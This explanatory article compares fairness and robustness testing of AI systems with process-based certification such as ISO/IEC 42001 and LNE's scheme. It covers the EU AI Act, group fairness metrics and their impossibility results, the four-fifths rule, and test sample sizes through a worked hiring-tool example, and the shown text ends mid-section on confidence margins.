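# Testing AI systems for fairness and robustness, and what process-based certification leaves unmeasured

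## System properties and organisational procedures

Fairness testing measures whether an AI system treats groups of people differently. Robustness testing measures how well the system maintains its performance when its inputs are corrupted, come from an unfamiliar source or have been deliberately altered. Both concern the behaviour of a particular system. For the best-known AI certificates, an auditor instead attests that an organisation follows certain management procedures, and sets no pass mark for the behaviour of anything the organisation builds.

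Suppose an employer is about to buy a hiring tool that scores applicants by comparing their CVs with the job description. Recruiters then invite people from the top of the list. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples for the EU AI Act, describes a similar tool. It takes in CVs, skills and past placements and produces scores or a ranking, such as the "top 5 candidates". Recruiters may override the ranking, but it remains a primary input to their decision.

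The vendor provides a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It also provides a test report from a laboratory that ran the tool on 1,000 old applications and counted its mistakes separately for men and women.

The employer can learn from the certificate that the vendor has procedures for identifying and handling AI risks, and that an outside auditor examined them and was satisfied. agrifoodTEF's *Certification of Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) of ISO/IEC 42001*, a listing from a European network of test facilities for farm technology, describes the service as one that "reviews and audits the company processes related to AI". The auditor need not have found out how often the tool rejects qualified women. The laboratory did find out, but only for one version of the tool and one batch of applications. The employer cannot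 learn from the laboratory's report what the vendor will do when a customer complains or when the next version comes out.

### Reading the test report

A model is the mathematical function that training produces. In the hiring tool, it turns the text of a CV into a number. An AI system is the model together with the software, data flow and rules of use through which it affects people. In the hiring tool, these include the program that extracts text from an uploaded file, the cut-off score below which no recruiter sees an application, and the instruction that recruiters may overrule the ranking. The legal definition in *Article 3*, from the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, is somewhat narrower because it covers a "machine-based system" and leaves out the recruiters.

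An error rate describes a system with its settings. If an employer lowers the cut-off on a hiring model, the same model will send more qualified people to interview, and more unqualified people too. A vendor who quotes an error rate for "the model" has therefore left out the settings that the rate depends on.

To count errors, the laboratory needs a test set of cases that the developers kept out of training, each with a known right answer. Under Article 3, developers fit the model's parameters to training data, tune the learning process on validation data, and keep testing data for "an independent evaluation" before the product goes on sale. The evaluation has to be independent because a model can do very well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything that carries over to new ones. In hiring, people have to judge what the right answer is. Suppose a panel of experienced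 recruiters read all 1,000 applications and marked each person as qualified or not.

A positive is then a person whom the tool shortlists, and a negative is a person whom it rejects. Each is true or false according to whether the tool agrees with the panel. The figures here are invented:

| Panel's judgement and tool's decision | Name | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified, shortlisted | True positive | 160 | 60 |
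| Qualified, rejected | False negative | 40 | 40 |
| Not qualified, shortlisted | False positive | 40 | 30 |
| Not qualified, rejected | True negative | 360 | 270 |
| All applicants | | 600 | 400 |

The tool agrees with the panel in 850 of 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 85%. It shortlists 160 of the 200 qualified men, a true positive rate of 80%, and 60 of the 100 qualified women, a rate of 60%. Although it rejects 40 qualified people in each group, a qualified woman is twice as likely as a qualified man to be rejected. The false positive rate, the share of unqualified people whom the tool shortlists, is 10% for both groups.

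The table alone cannot show whether the tool is unfair. The 20-point gap in true positive rates is a fairness metric, which anyone can compute from the counts. Fairness itself is a moral or legal idea about how an employer ought to treat applicants, so it takes a further argument to get from the gap to a conclusion about fairness. The vendor might point to the equal false positive rates, and a rejected applicant to the unequal true positive rates, and both would be correct about the numbers. A court would also consider what the law forbids and whether the employer had a good reason for using the tool. The counts also reproduce any errors in the panel's judgments. If the recruiters undervalued women's careers, some of the 270 "true negatives" are women who could have done the job, and the table cannot be used to identify them.

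Robustness needs its own measurement because accuracy is an average over the test set as it stands. Suppose the laboratory prints the same 1,000 CVs, scans them and runs the tool again, and accuracy drops from 85% to 70% although the applicants haven't changed. A rival tool that scored 82% both times would be less accurate on clean files but more robust to scanning, and an employer who receives a lot of scanned CVs should probably prefer it. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a checklist with one item for documented accuracy and error rates and another for robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". But both are yes-or-no items, which a company can tick once it has done and recorded the work, whatever the results.

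### Who checks whom

A certificate like the vendor's involves three kinds of body. A standards body writes the requirements. A certification body audits organisations or products against them and issues the certificate. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent to do so.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not issue certificates or let others use its logo in connection with them, although companies are often described as "ISO-certified". It defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a "product, service or system" meets specific requirements, which covers both a tested tool and an audited office. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the standard for bodies that certify management systems, which are the policies, roles, records and reviews by which an organisation controls its work. ISO recommends in its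 help pages that certifiers follow this standard, but leaves them to decide whether to seek accreditation, usually from the national accreditation body. An unaccredited certifier may still be a good one, but the buyer has less evidence by which to judge it.

Accreditation adds confidence in the certifier, but its connection to the hiring tool is indirect. The accreditation body examines the certifier, the certifier examines the vendor, and the vendor examines the tool. If the certification is purely procedural, only the vendor has to measure how the tool behaves or pay someone else to do so.

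### Certifying a process, a product or a person

LNE, the French national laboratory for metrology and testing, works on both system properties and organisational procedures. In the presentation *AI Processes Certification*, Delaborde, who heads LNE's department for AI evaluation and cybersecurity, distinguishes three kinds of certification. Process certification attests that developers built the AI function properly. Product certification attests that the function behaves as required, which means testing it. Certification of people attests that those who develop or use AI are competent. Delaborde lists differences between sectors, the cost of testing and the state of test methods as the obstacles to product certification.

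LNE chose to certify processes. Its scheme covers four of them:

- design, which turns a customer's need into specifications;
- development, which turns the specifications into a version ready for evaluation;
- evaluation, which checks that version against the specifications before release;
- maintenance, which keeps the system within the specifications once it is in use.

An auditor reviews the application, visits the site and records any departures from the requirements. A committee then decides whether to grant certification. Follow-up audits take place at 12 and 24 months, and certification is due for renewal after three years.

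Such a scheme does require testing. By Delaborde's account, the developer must document its evaluation protocol and metrics, identify potential biases, evaluate robustness, test in real operating conditions and keep the people who evaluate separate from the people who develop. A vendor that had never looked at error rates by sex would have to explain why. But the scheme does not set the results a system must achieve. It imposes objectives without prescribing technical solutions, and the developer agrees the acceptance criteria with its customer. If the customer accepts a 20-point gap in error rates between men and women, or never asks about one, nothing in the scheme as Delaborde outlines it rules the tool out. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* explains that the standard applies to every sector that uses machine learning, so it does not set requirements for AI functions, since these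 depend on how the functions are used. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, wrote that LNE checks "the way things are done, not the results obtained" when it reported the first certificate, awarded to the consultancy Axionable.

LNE's own marketing is less careful. On the same page where it disclaims any requirements for AI functions, LNE tells developers that certification lets them guarantee the performance of their algorithms. LNE's *ISO 42001 certification* goes further and presents the process certificate as reliably demonstrating levels of performance and robustness. A charitable reading is possible because Delaborde's outline includes a product sheet on which the developer states the system's performance and limits. A buyer may well see numbers, but they come from the developer, and LNE has set no threshold for them.

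LNE runs a separate service for testing the properties of AI systems. Its AI assessment laboratory has been active since 2008 and has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations. LNE says the laboratory produces test reports on the performance and robustness of a given system and works to trace the causes of bias. Tests for robots range from simulations with several million variations of the environment to trials in a climatic chamber. A test report is not a product certificate, because a laboratory can measure a system without anyone having decided what performance is acceptable. In test-based certification, a third party attests that a particular system met stated performance requirements when tested.

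The process approach has the advantage of remaining valid when the system is updated. The vendor may release a dozen versions of the hiring tool during the three years of an LNE certificate, and a laboratory test of the first is weak evidence about the twelfth. Good procedures ought to catch a version that has got worse, but only a test of that version can confirm that they do.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

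The AI Act contains both kinds of requirement. Among the systems it permits, its strictest rules apply to those it classes as high-risk. A system can be classed as high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or because it has a use listed in Annex III. Annex III includes recruitment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. The Act calls the vendor the provider and the employer the deployer. Three articles are relevant to the vendor's two documents.

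The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Providers must examine the data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The article does not specify a fairness metric or a largest permissible gap, but providers must state what they assume the data measure. In the hiring case, they would have to write down that "qualified" stands for one panel's opinion.

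Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to which, and data protection law normally forbids processing information about traits such as ethnic origin or health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act with a new Article 4a that permits this processing, exceptionally and under safeguards, where it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. The permission previously covered only providers of high-risk systems but now extends to deployers, so the employer could run such a comparison too.

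*Article 15* (European Commission) deals with the system's behaviour. It requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle, but does not specify what level is appropriate. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the provider's security measures must, where appropriate, address adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model err. The article also tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which implies that legislators had no agreed way to measure these properties in 2024. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

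The European Commission's *Article 17* deals with the organisation, requiring providers to run a quality management system and document it as "written policies, procedures and instructions". The system must cover, among other things, data management, record-keeping, who is accountable for what, and which tests the provider will carry out and how often. Of the articles, this one is the most similar to the vendor's certificate.

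For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, no outside body checks the system before it goes on sale. In the recitals of the 2026 amendment, the Council of the European Union (2026) and the Parliament note that outside assessment under that annex currently concerns only biometric systems. A hiring vendor therefore carries out its own conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. Where an outside body does take part, it assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*.

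None of the three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I is now 2 August 2028. The European Union kept a wide exemption for systems already on the market before the relevant date, which must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and then stays much the same could remain exempt indefinitely, unless the provider intends it for public authorities, in which case it must comply by 2 August 2030.

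The legislators gave late standards as one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU cites in its Official Journal, so that a company following it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, recounts that the Commission requested such standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 one had appeared, the quality management standard EN 18286, which BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links to Article 17. The others were still in development. A vendor can therefore currently earn the presumption for its procedures, but not for its data or the robustness of its tool.

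The choice of evidence about the tool itself therefore remains open. A tester can compare error rates between groups, as in the table of applicants, and work out how much a sample of that size can establish. They can also change one detail of a CV, such as the name, and see whether the score changes. Stress tests expose the system to damaged or hostile inputs, and for some models a mathematical proof can rule out any change of output within a stated range of inputs. Once the tool is in use, the employer or a regulator can observe what happens to real applicants. In certification, a third party vouches for the vendor's procedures or, in a few schemes, for the system's test results. Each of these measurements is only as useful as the test behind it, which has to measure the property people care about and give the same result when someone else repeats it.

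## Comparing error rates between groups

The hiring tool's true positive rates for men and women differ by 20 points. This difference is one of dozens of group fairness metrics that researchers have proposed, and a tool can satisfy one metric and fail another on the same applicants. Better engineering often can't fix this, because several of the metrics conflict whenever one group has a larger share of qualified people than the other.

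### Five metrics and the complaints behind them

Write D = 1 when the tool selects an applicant, Y = 1 when the applicant really is qualified, and S for the tool's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pr(D = 1 | A) is then the share of group A that the tool selects. For two groups, A and B:

- Demographic parity, or statistical parity: Pr(D = 1 | A) = Pr(D = 1 | B). The tool selects the same share of each group. This addresses the complaint that people from one group rarely get an interview.
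- Equal opportunity: Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, B). The true positive rates match. The complaint here comes from qualified people whom the tool passes over more often than qualified people in the other group.
- Equalised odds: equal opportunity, and also Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, B). The false positive rates match too, so nobody can object that unqualified people from the other group slip through more easily.
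- Predictive parity: Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, B). The share of selected people who are qualified (the precision, or positive predictive value) is the same. Without it, a place on the shortlist is weaker evidence of merit for one group, and recruiters may learn to discount it.
- Calibration within groups: Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, B) = s, for every score s. Of the people who score 0.7, 70% are qualified in each group. This addresses the complaint that the same score means different things for different people.

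Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was flawed in two ways. It permits a vendor to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. It also rules out a perfect tool whenever the groups differ in the proportion of people who are qualified. Their method leaves the trained model unchanged and sets a separate cut-off for each group, randomising some decisions where necessary, so that the error rates match. An American employer could not simply adopt it, since the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

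Calibration compares groups at each score, whereas predictive parity compares everyone above the cut-off. Suppose that, in both groups, 90% of applicants who score 0.9 and 60% of those who score 0.6 are qualified, and that the tool selects applicants with either score. If most of group A's selected applicants score 0.9 and most of group B's score 0.6, group A's shortlist has higher precision even though each score means the same in both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a practical reason for wanting calibration. If a score of 0.6 meant a 70% chance of being qualified in one group and 50% in the other, a recruiter would have a clear incentive to treat applicants with that score differently depending on their group.

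### Two groups of 1,000 applicants

Suppose that 1,000 people apply from each group, that half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified, and that the tool has the same error rates in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Qualified, selected | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Not qualified, selected | 50 | 80 |
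| Not qualified, rejected | 450 | 720 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| All selected | 450 | 240 |
| Precision | 89% | 67% |

Equalised odds holds exactly, so equal opportunity does too. Demographic parity fails, because the tool selects 45% of group A and 24% of group B. Group B's impact ratio, its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is 24/45, or 0.53. Predictive parity also fails, because 89% of the people selected in group A are qualified, compared with 67% in group B. The counts contain no scores, but if the decision is treated as a two-level score, calibration fails too. Among rejected people, 18% are qualified in group A and 5% in group B.

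Equalizing the selection rates would cause errors. If the tool selected 450 people from group B, at least 250 of them would be unqualified, because the group has only 200 qualified members. If it selected only 240 people from group A, it would reject at least 260 qualified people. A perfect tool would select 500 people from group A and 200 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.40, so anyone who judged the two tools by that ratio alone would prefer the one that makes mistakes.

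This argument against demographic parity assumes that the base rates are accurate. In hiring, they come from a panel's opinions. In criminal justice, they usually come from arrests, and if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's base rate will be higher for reasons unrelated to how its members behave. Demographic parity has the advantage of not using these labels, which the other four metrics depend on. Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every metric based only on predictions, outcomes and group membership. Two situations can produce identical statistics but differ in how the data arose and in what people would intuitively call fair.

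### Why precision and error rates conflict

The conflict in the table follows from one line of algebra. In a group of N people with base rate p, the tool selects p × TPR × N qualified people and (1 − p) × FPR × N unqualified ones, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a selected person is qualified. With PPV for precision:

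PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR]

The first factor on the right is the odds before the tool makes a choice. The second depends only on the error rates, and in the example it is 80/10 = 8 for both groups. Group A starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 8 to 1, which is a precision of 89%. Group B starts at 1 to 4 and ends at 2 to 1, which is a precision of 67%. If two groups have equal error rates, their starting odds are multiplied by the same number, so groups with different starting odds must end with different odds.

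Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote the same relation with FNR for the false negative rate, which is 1 − TPR:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates and the tool has the same precision in both, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. The only exceptions are tools with no false positives, whose precision is 100% in both groups, and useless tools that select no qualified people. To raise precision in group B to 89% while still selecting the same 160 qualified people, the vendor would have to cut group B's false positive rate from 10% to 2.5%. An unqualified member of group A would then be four times as likely to be selected as an unqualified member of group B.

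Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk label. Northpointe replied that its scores satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova analysed records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found support for both claims. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had equal precision at cut-offs of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale, but its error rates differed across the whole range. Because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, any cut-off with equal precision had to produce some difference in error rates.

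The argument doesn't settle which metric a court should care about, but Chouldechova calculated how unequal error rates can affect prison sentences. If judges give a longer sentence to everyone above the cut-off and a shorter one to everyone below it, then among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two sentences. With sentences of one and three years and a 20-percentage-point gap, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate would spend almost five months longer in prison on average.

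Kleinberg and colleagues proved a parallel result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. They set three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for both groups' qualified members (balance for the positive class), and the same average score for both groups' unqualified members (balance for the negative class). A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. This holds for any method of scoring, including human judgment.

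Let y be the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people, and suppose both averages are the same in both groups. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, or (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y). In group A, with a base rate of 50%, this becomes x = 1 − y. In group B, with a base rate of 20%, it becomes 4x = 1 − y. Both can be true only if x = 0 and y = 1, so every qualified person must score 1 and every unqualified person must score 0.

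### Settling for approximate equality

Few employers would insist that rates match exactly, and Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that the theorems are much less restrictive once one allows a margin. They rounded all rates to whole percentage points and counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that are mathematically possible for two groups. The count rose from 3,640 with no margin to 199,314 with a ten-point margin. With a five-point margin, they found many combinations as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points.

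The reply only partly works in the example, where the base rates differ by 30 points. If group A's error rates stay the same, its precision is 89%, so group B's must be at least 84%. That requires a false positive rate of about 4% or less in group B, even if its true positive rate rises to 85%. But group B's false positive rate must also be within five points of group A's 10%, so it cannot be below 5%. Adjusting group B alone is therefore not enough.

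A more accurate tool could pass. If it kept the true positive rate at 80% in both groups and had false positive rates of 8% in group A and 3% in group B, its precision would be 91% and 87%, and all three gaps would be five points or less. The vendor would have to reduce group B's false positives from 80 to 24. The tool would then select 440 people from group A and 184 from group B, lowering the impact ratio from 0.53 to 0.42.

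Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a method nearly meets their three conditions, its predictions must be nearly perfect or the base rates must be nearly equal. This is compatible with the counts, because "nearly" can include a wide range of results when the tolerance is five points, and the two papers use different conditions. Still, the better tool above passes because its predictions are closer to perfect.

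*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) adds demographic parity to equalised odds and predictive parity. Its method adjusts a finished model's outputs to come as close as possible to satisfying all three, and in the paper's experiments it improved fairness on the different definitions with little loss of performance. In the example, however, even the best achievable result may not be very close. Selection rate times precision always equals base rate times true positive rate, since both products give the share of the group that is qualified and selected. If selection rate and precision match across groups, group B's true positive rate has to be two and a half times group A's.

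A tolerance in percentage points is a weak test when a tool shortlists only a small share of people. If a tool selected 10% of group A and 5% of group B, each with 90% precision, the groups would be within five points of each other on every metric, but people in group A would be selected at twice the rate.

Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets covering 16 prediction tasks. For a task with diabetes records from Bangladesh, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, they found acceptable selections only when choosing 5–10% of the patients. For one Ukrainian exam, with base rates of 4% and 11%, no selection of any size was acceptable. A small gap in base rates therefore doesn't guarantee that a fair selection exists, particularly when the outcome is rare. The positive results are also weaker than they may look, because the search program had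 access to everyone's true outcome. They show that an acceptable selection existed, but a hiring tool would have to find one from the CVs.

### The four-fifths rule

An impact ratio of 0.53 would fall below the threshold set by the four-fifths rule in the United States' 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). New York City's bias audits of hiring tools use the same ratio of selection rates.

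The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference may count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers, because chance can more easily explain a gap in a small sample. When an employer selects five out of ten people from one group and three out of ten from another, the ratio is 0.6, and selecting one more person from the second group would raise it to 0.8. Agencies also look first at the whole hiring process, and would not usually examine the tool if the interviews happened to cancel out its effect.

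Adverse impact does not by itself establish discrimination, because the guidelines let an employer justify a procedure by validating it, which means showing with evidence that it is related to the job. They also expect the employer to look for equally valid alternatives with less impact. The underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, works similarly. Once a plaintiff shows that a particular procedure causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A figure of 0.53 would therefore lead to a dispute over whether "qualified", as the tool predicts it, has much to do with the work.

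Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that computer scientists turned the four-fifths rule into a mathematical definition of disparate impact and built it into popular fairness software. In court, they explain, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish disparate impact, and judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance. The choice of comparison population also depends on the facts of the case. The mathematical version compares a minority with the majority, whereas the guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Its result also changes if one compares rejection rates instead of selection rates. An employer who selects 95% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.84, yet rejects the second group four times as often.

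*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) recounts that the EEOC itself called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" that may be inappropriate in some circumstances. The guidelines are not binding legislation. EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan that its power to make such rules under Title VII covers only procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

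The rule may soon lose its official status. Law firm NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines' framework is inconsistent with Title VII, and that the government's personnel office then dropped its references to them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists the EEOC's plan to rescind the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* adds that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Title VII, private lawsuits and state enforcement would remain, so employers would still have to defend their selection procedures, but without the EEOC's guidance on how to do so.

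### Groups within groups

A tool can have equal error rates for men and women, and for two ethnic groups, but very different rates for combinations of sex and ethnicity. Suppose it selects 90% of qualified white men and qualified black women, but only 70% of qualified white women and qualified black men. If the four groups are the same size, the true positive rate is 80% for men, for women, for white applicants and for black applicants. A tester who compared rates by sex and then by race would find no gap. The federal guidelines call for records by sex and by race or ethnic group, but do not list the combinations.

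Checking the combinations makes the metrics harder to reconcile. A group's base rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' base rates, so, as Bell and colleagues point out, the widest gap between subgroups is at least as large as the gap between the whole groups. If group A's base rate were 50% for both sexes, and group B's were 10% for men and 30% for women, or 20% overall, the widest gap would grow from 30 points to 40. Subgroups also contain fewer people, so every estimate is less certain. Testers have to stop dividing at some point, which leaves any smaller subgroups unexamined.

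### Fairness to individuals

All five metrics are averages over groups. In group B of the worked example, the tool rejects 40 qualified people and selects 80 unqualified people. The tool still satisfies equalised odds, so none of the 40 has grounds for complaint under that metric.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start instead from the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. They assume a distance d(x, y) between any two people, running from 0 for people who are alike for the purposes of the task to 1 for people who are entirely different. For a yes-or-no decision, their condition becomes:

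|Pr(select x) − Pr(select y)| ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y

If the distance between two applicants is 0.1, their chances of selection may differ by at most ten percentage points. A tool with a fixed cut-off will generally fail this condition, because it is certain to select a person just above the cut-off and reject a near-identical person just below it. To pass, it would need some randomness around the cut-off. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance always passes, so the condition has to be combined with some measure of how useful the selections are. Dwork and colleagues showed how to use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the most useful classifier that satisfies the condition.

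The disagreement over groups remains under individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues proved that their condition guarantees demographic parity only if the two groups have nearly the same distribution of people under d. If d reflects qualifications, groups A and B are far apart, and a tool can meet the condition for every pair of people while selecting many more from group A.

The approach also depends on someone supplying the distance metric d. Consider an applicant with ten years of continuous experience and another with eight years and a two-year break to care for a child. If the distance between them is zero, any difference in their chances is unfair. If it is 0.3, a large difference is acceptable. Know-Center, an Austrian research centre, notes in a white paper that a person may have less experience because employers discriminated against them earlier, so a distance based on experience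 would carry that discrimination into the new decision. Dwork and colleagues described justifying the metric as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They wanted it to be public and open to revision, and imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

Later research has relaxed this requirement somewhat. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) considers a developer who knows the distance only for a sample of pairs. No method can then guarantee the condition for everyone, but a weaker guarantee is possible. Someone must still judge the sampled pairs, and *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) warns that different judgements of similarity can themselves introduce bias. Group metrics probably dominate in practice mainly because a tester can compute them from a table of counts without first deciding what makes two people alike.

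### What the ISO documents offer

ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, have published two documents on bias. One, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021), describes sources of bias and ways of measuring it. It has separate clauses on equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality (equal false positive rates). It is a technical report, which in ISO's system contains information but no requirements, so it cannot impose a pass mark.

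ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), covers what to do with the measurements. It describes techniques for reducing bias at each stage of a system's life, from annotating the data and adjusting the training to testing the finished system and monitoring it in use. The European standards bodies approved it in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years. After two years, their members are to comment on whether it should become a full European standard. They are also drafting a separate standard on bias, prEN 18283, for the AI Act.

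The stated scope of TS 12791 does not include a pass mark either, and it would be hard to write one that suited every classification and regression task in organisations of every size. Both documents deal with acceptance criteria under a project's inception, which leaves the people responsible for the project to set the figure. Know-Center similarly concluded that developers have to define the fairness criteria for their own application, and that a certifier can then attest only that the application is fair by those criteria. The tool in the worked example would pass if its vendor chose to require true positive rates within five points of each other, but fail if the vendor chose to require an impact ratio of at least 0.8.

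## How much a test sample can show

A vendor's promise that true positive rates will be within five points of each other applies to future applicants, but a laboratory can check it only on the applicants it has. In the test report on the hiring tool, the rates were 80% for 200 qualified men and 60% for 100 qualified women. A different 1,000 applications from the same source would have given somewhat different figures. The 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, runs from 9 to 31 points. The whole interval is above five points, so the laboratory can reject the vendor's promise, but it can't tell whether the gap is moderate or very large.

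### Three conditions for a valid test

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, objected that the draft AI Act demanded a great deal of documentation but no testable level of quality. They want statistical testing to be the mandatory core of conformity assessment. Nobody can work out from the training procedure how a large model will behave, and a model that handles several inputs correctly may fail on another one in their midst. Developers therefore have to measure its failure rate, much as drug trials measure whether a medicine works. A valid measurement has three parts:

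1. A defined application domain. The developer describes how someone could draw one random case at a time from everything the system is meant to handle, clearly enough for outside engineers to understand it in the same way. For a medical system, this includes the type of X-ray machine and the ethnicity of the patients. For the hiring tool, it would include the jobs, countries, languages and file formats.
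2. Minimum performance requirements based on risk. The developer works out what harm each kind of error could do and sets the highest rate that would be acceptable. Non-discrimination needs a metric and a figure too.
3. A test on independent random samples from that domain. The tester draws them after training, so that no information about them can have reached the model or the engineers who designed it.

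Without the first part, there is nothing to draw a random sample from. Without the second, the tool can neither pass nor fail.

The final Act still requires "sufficiently representative" data. Nessler and colleagues consider that phrase meaningless for a test set unless the set is a random sample from a defined population. But they go too far in calling rules about training data futile at best. A test reveals bias only against groups that the tester has recorded and sampled in sufficient numbers, so examining the training data may expose problems that the test would miss.

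Doms, a co-author, works for TÜV AUSTRIA, a certifier that sells this kind of test as part of its AI certificate, and the paper promotes the certificate. The statistics are standard and don't depend on who makes the argument, but the proposal to make such testing compulsory would create customers for TÜV AUSTRIA.

### Uses without a stable population

Many uses of AI systems have no stable population to sample. A hiring tool may serve hundreds of employers with different applicants, and those applicants will change when unemployment rises or when people learn what the tool scores highly. After such a change, a random sample of last year's applications no longer represents the current applicants.

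Chatbots are harder to test because their users choose the inputs. Nessler and colleagues think a tester could sample typical first prompts and measure how often the answers are wrong or discriminatory. They concede that it is nearly impossible to predict what a chatbot will produce for someone who keeps rephrasing a request to get a particular output. They also say that certification has not solved the problem of differences between the data used in development and the data encountered in use. They limit their method mainly to "locked" systems, which don't change between assessments.

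The objection limits what a test can establish, but doesn't make testing pointless. If a vendor defined the domain as applications for nursing jobs at Austrian hospitals in 2026, a valid test would support a claim about those applications, though the claim would be narrow and soon out of date. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial remedy with a test that runs continuously on incoming data and allows for changes in the model or the population. But the test can detect a change only after data on the people affected starts to arrive.

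### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tester runs a system on n independent cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/n. With 3,000 cases, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, the system could still make 1,000 errors in a million uses.

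The bound depends on the cases being independent. If the 3,000 cases are ten X-rays from each of 300 patients, and a patient's images all succeed or fail together, the tester effectively has 300 cases and a bound of 1%. A milder version of this problem appears in *Same Model, Different People* (2026), an analysis of how reproducible fairness audits are. One of its comparisons of true positive rates by race uses groups with 43 and 31 hospital readmissions, which come from 38 and 24 patients.

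For a true positive rate, only the qualified people count. The approximate 95% margin for a rate r measured on n people is:

1.96 × √[r × (1 − r) / n]

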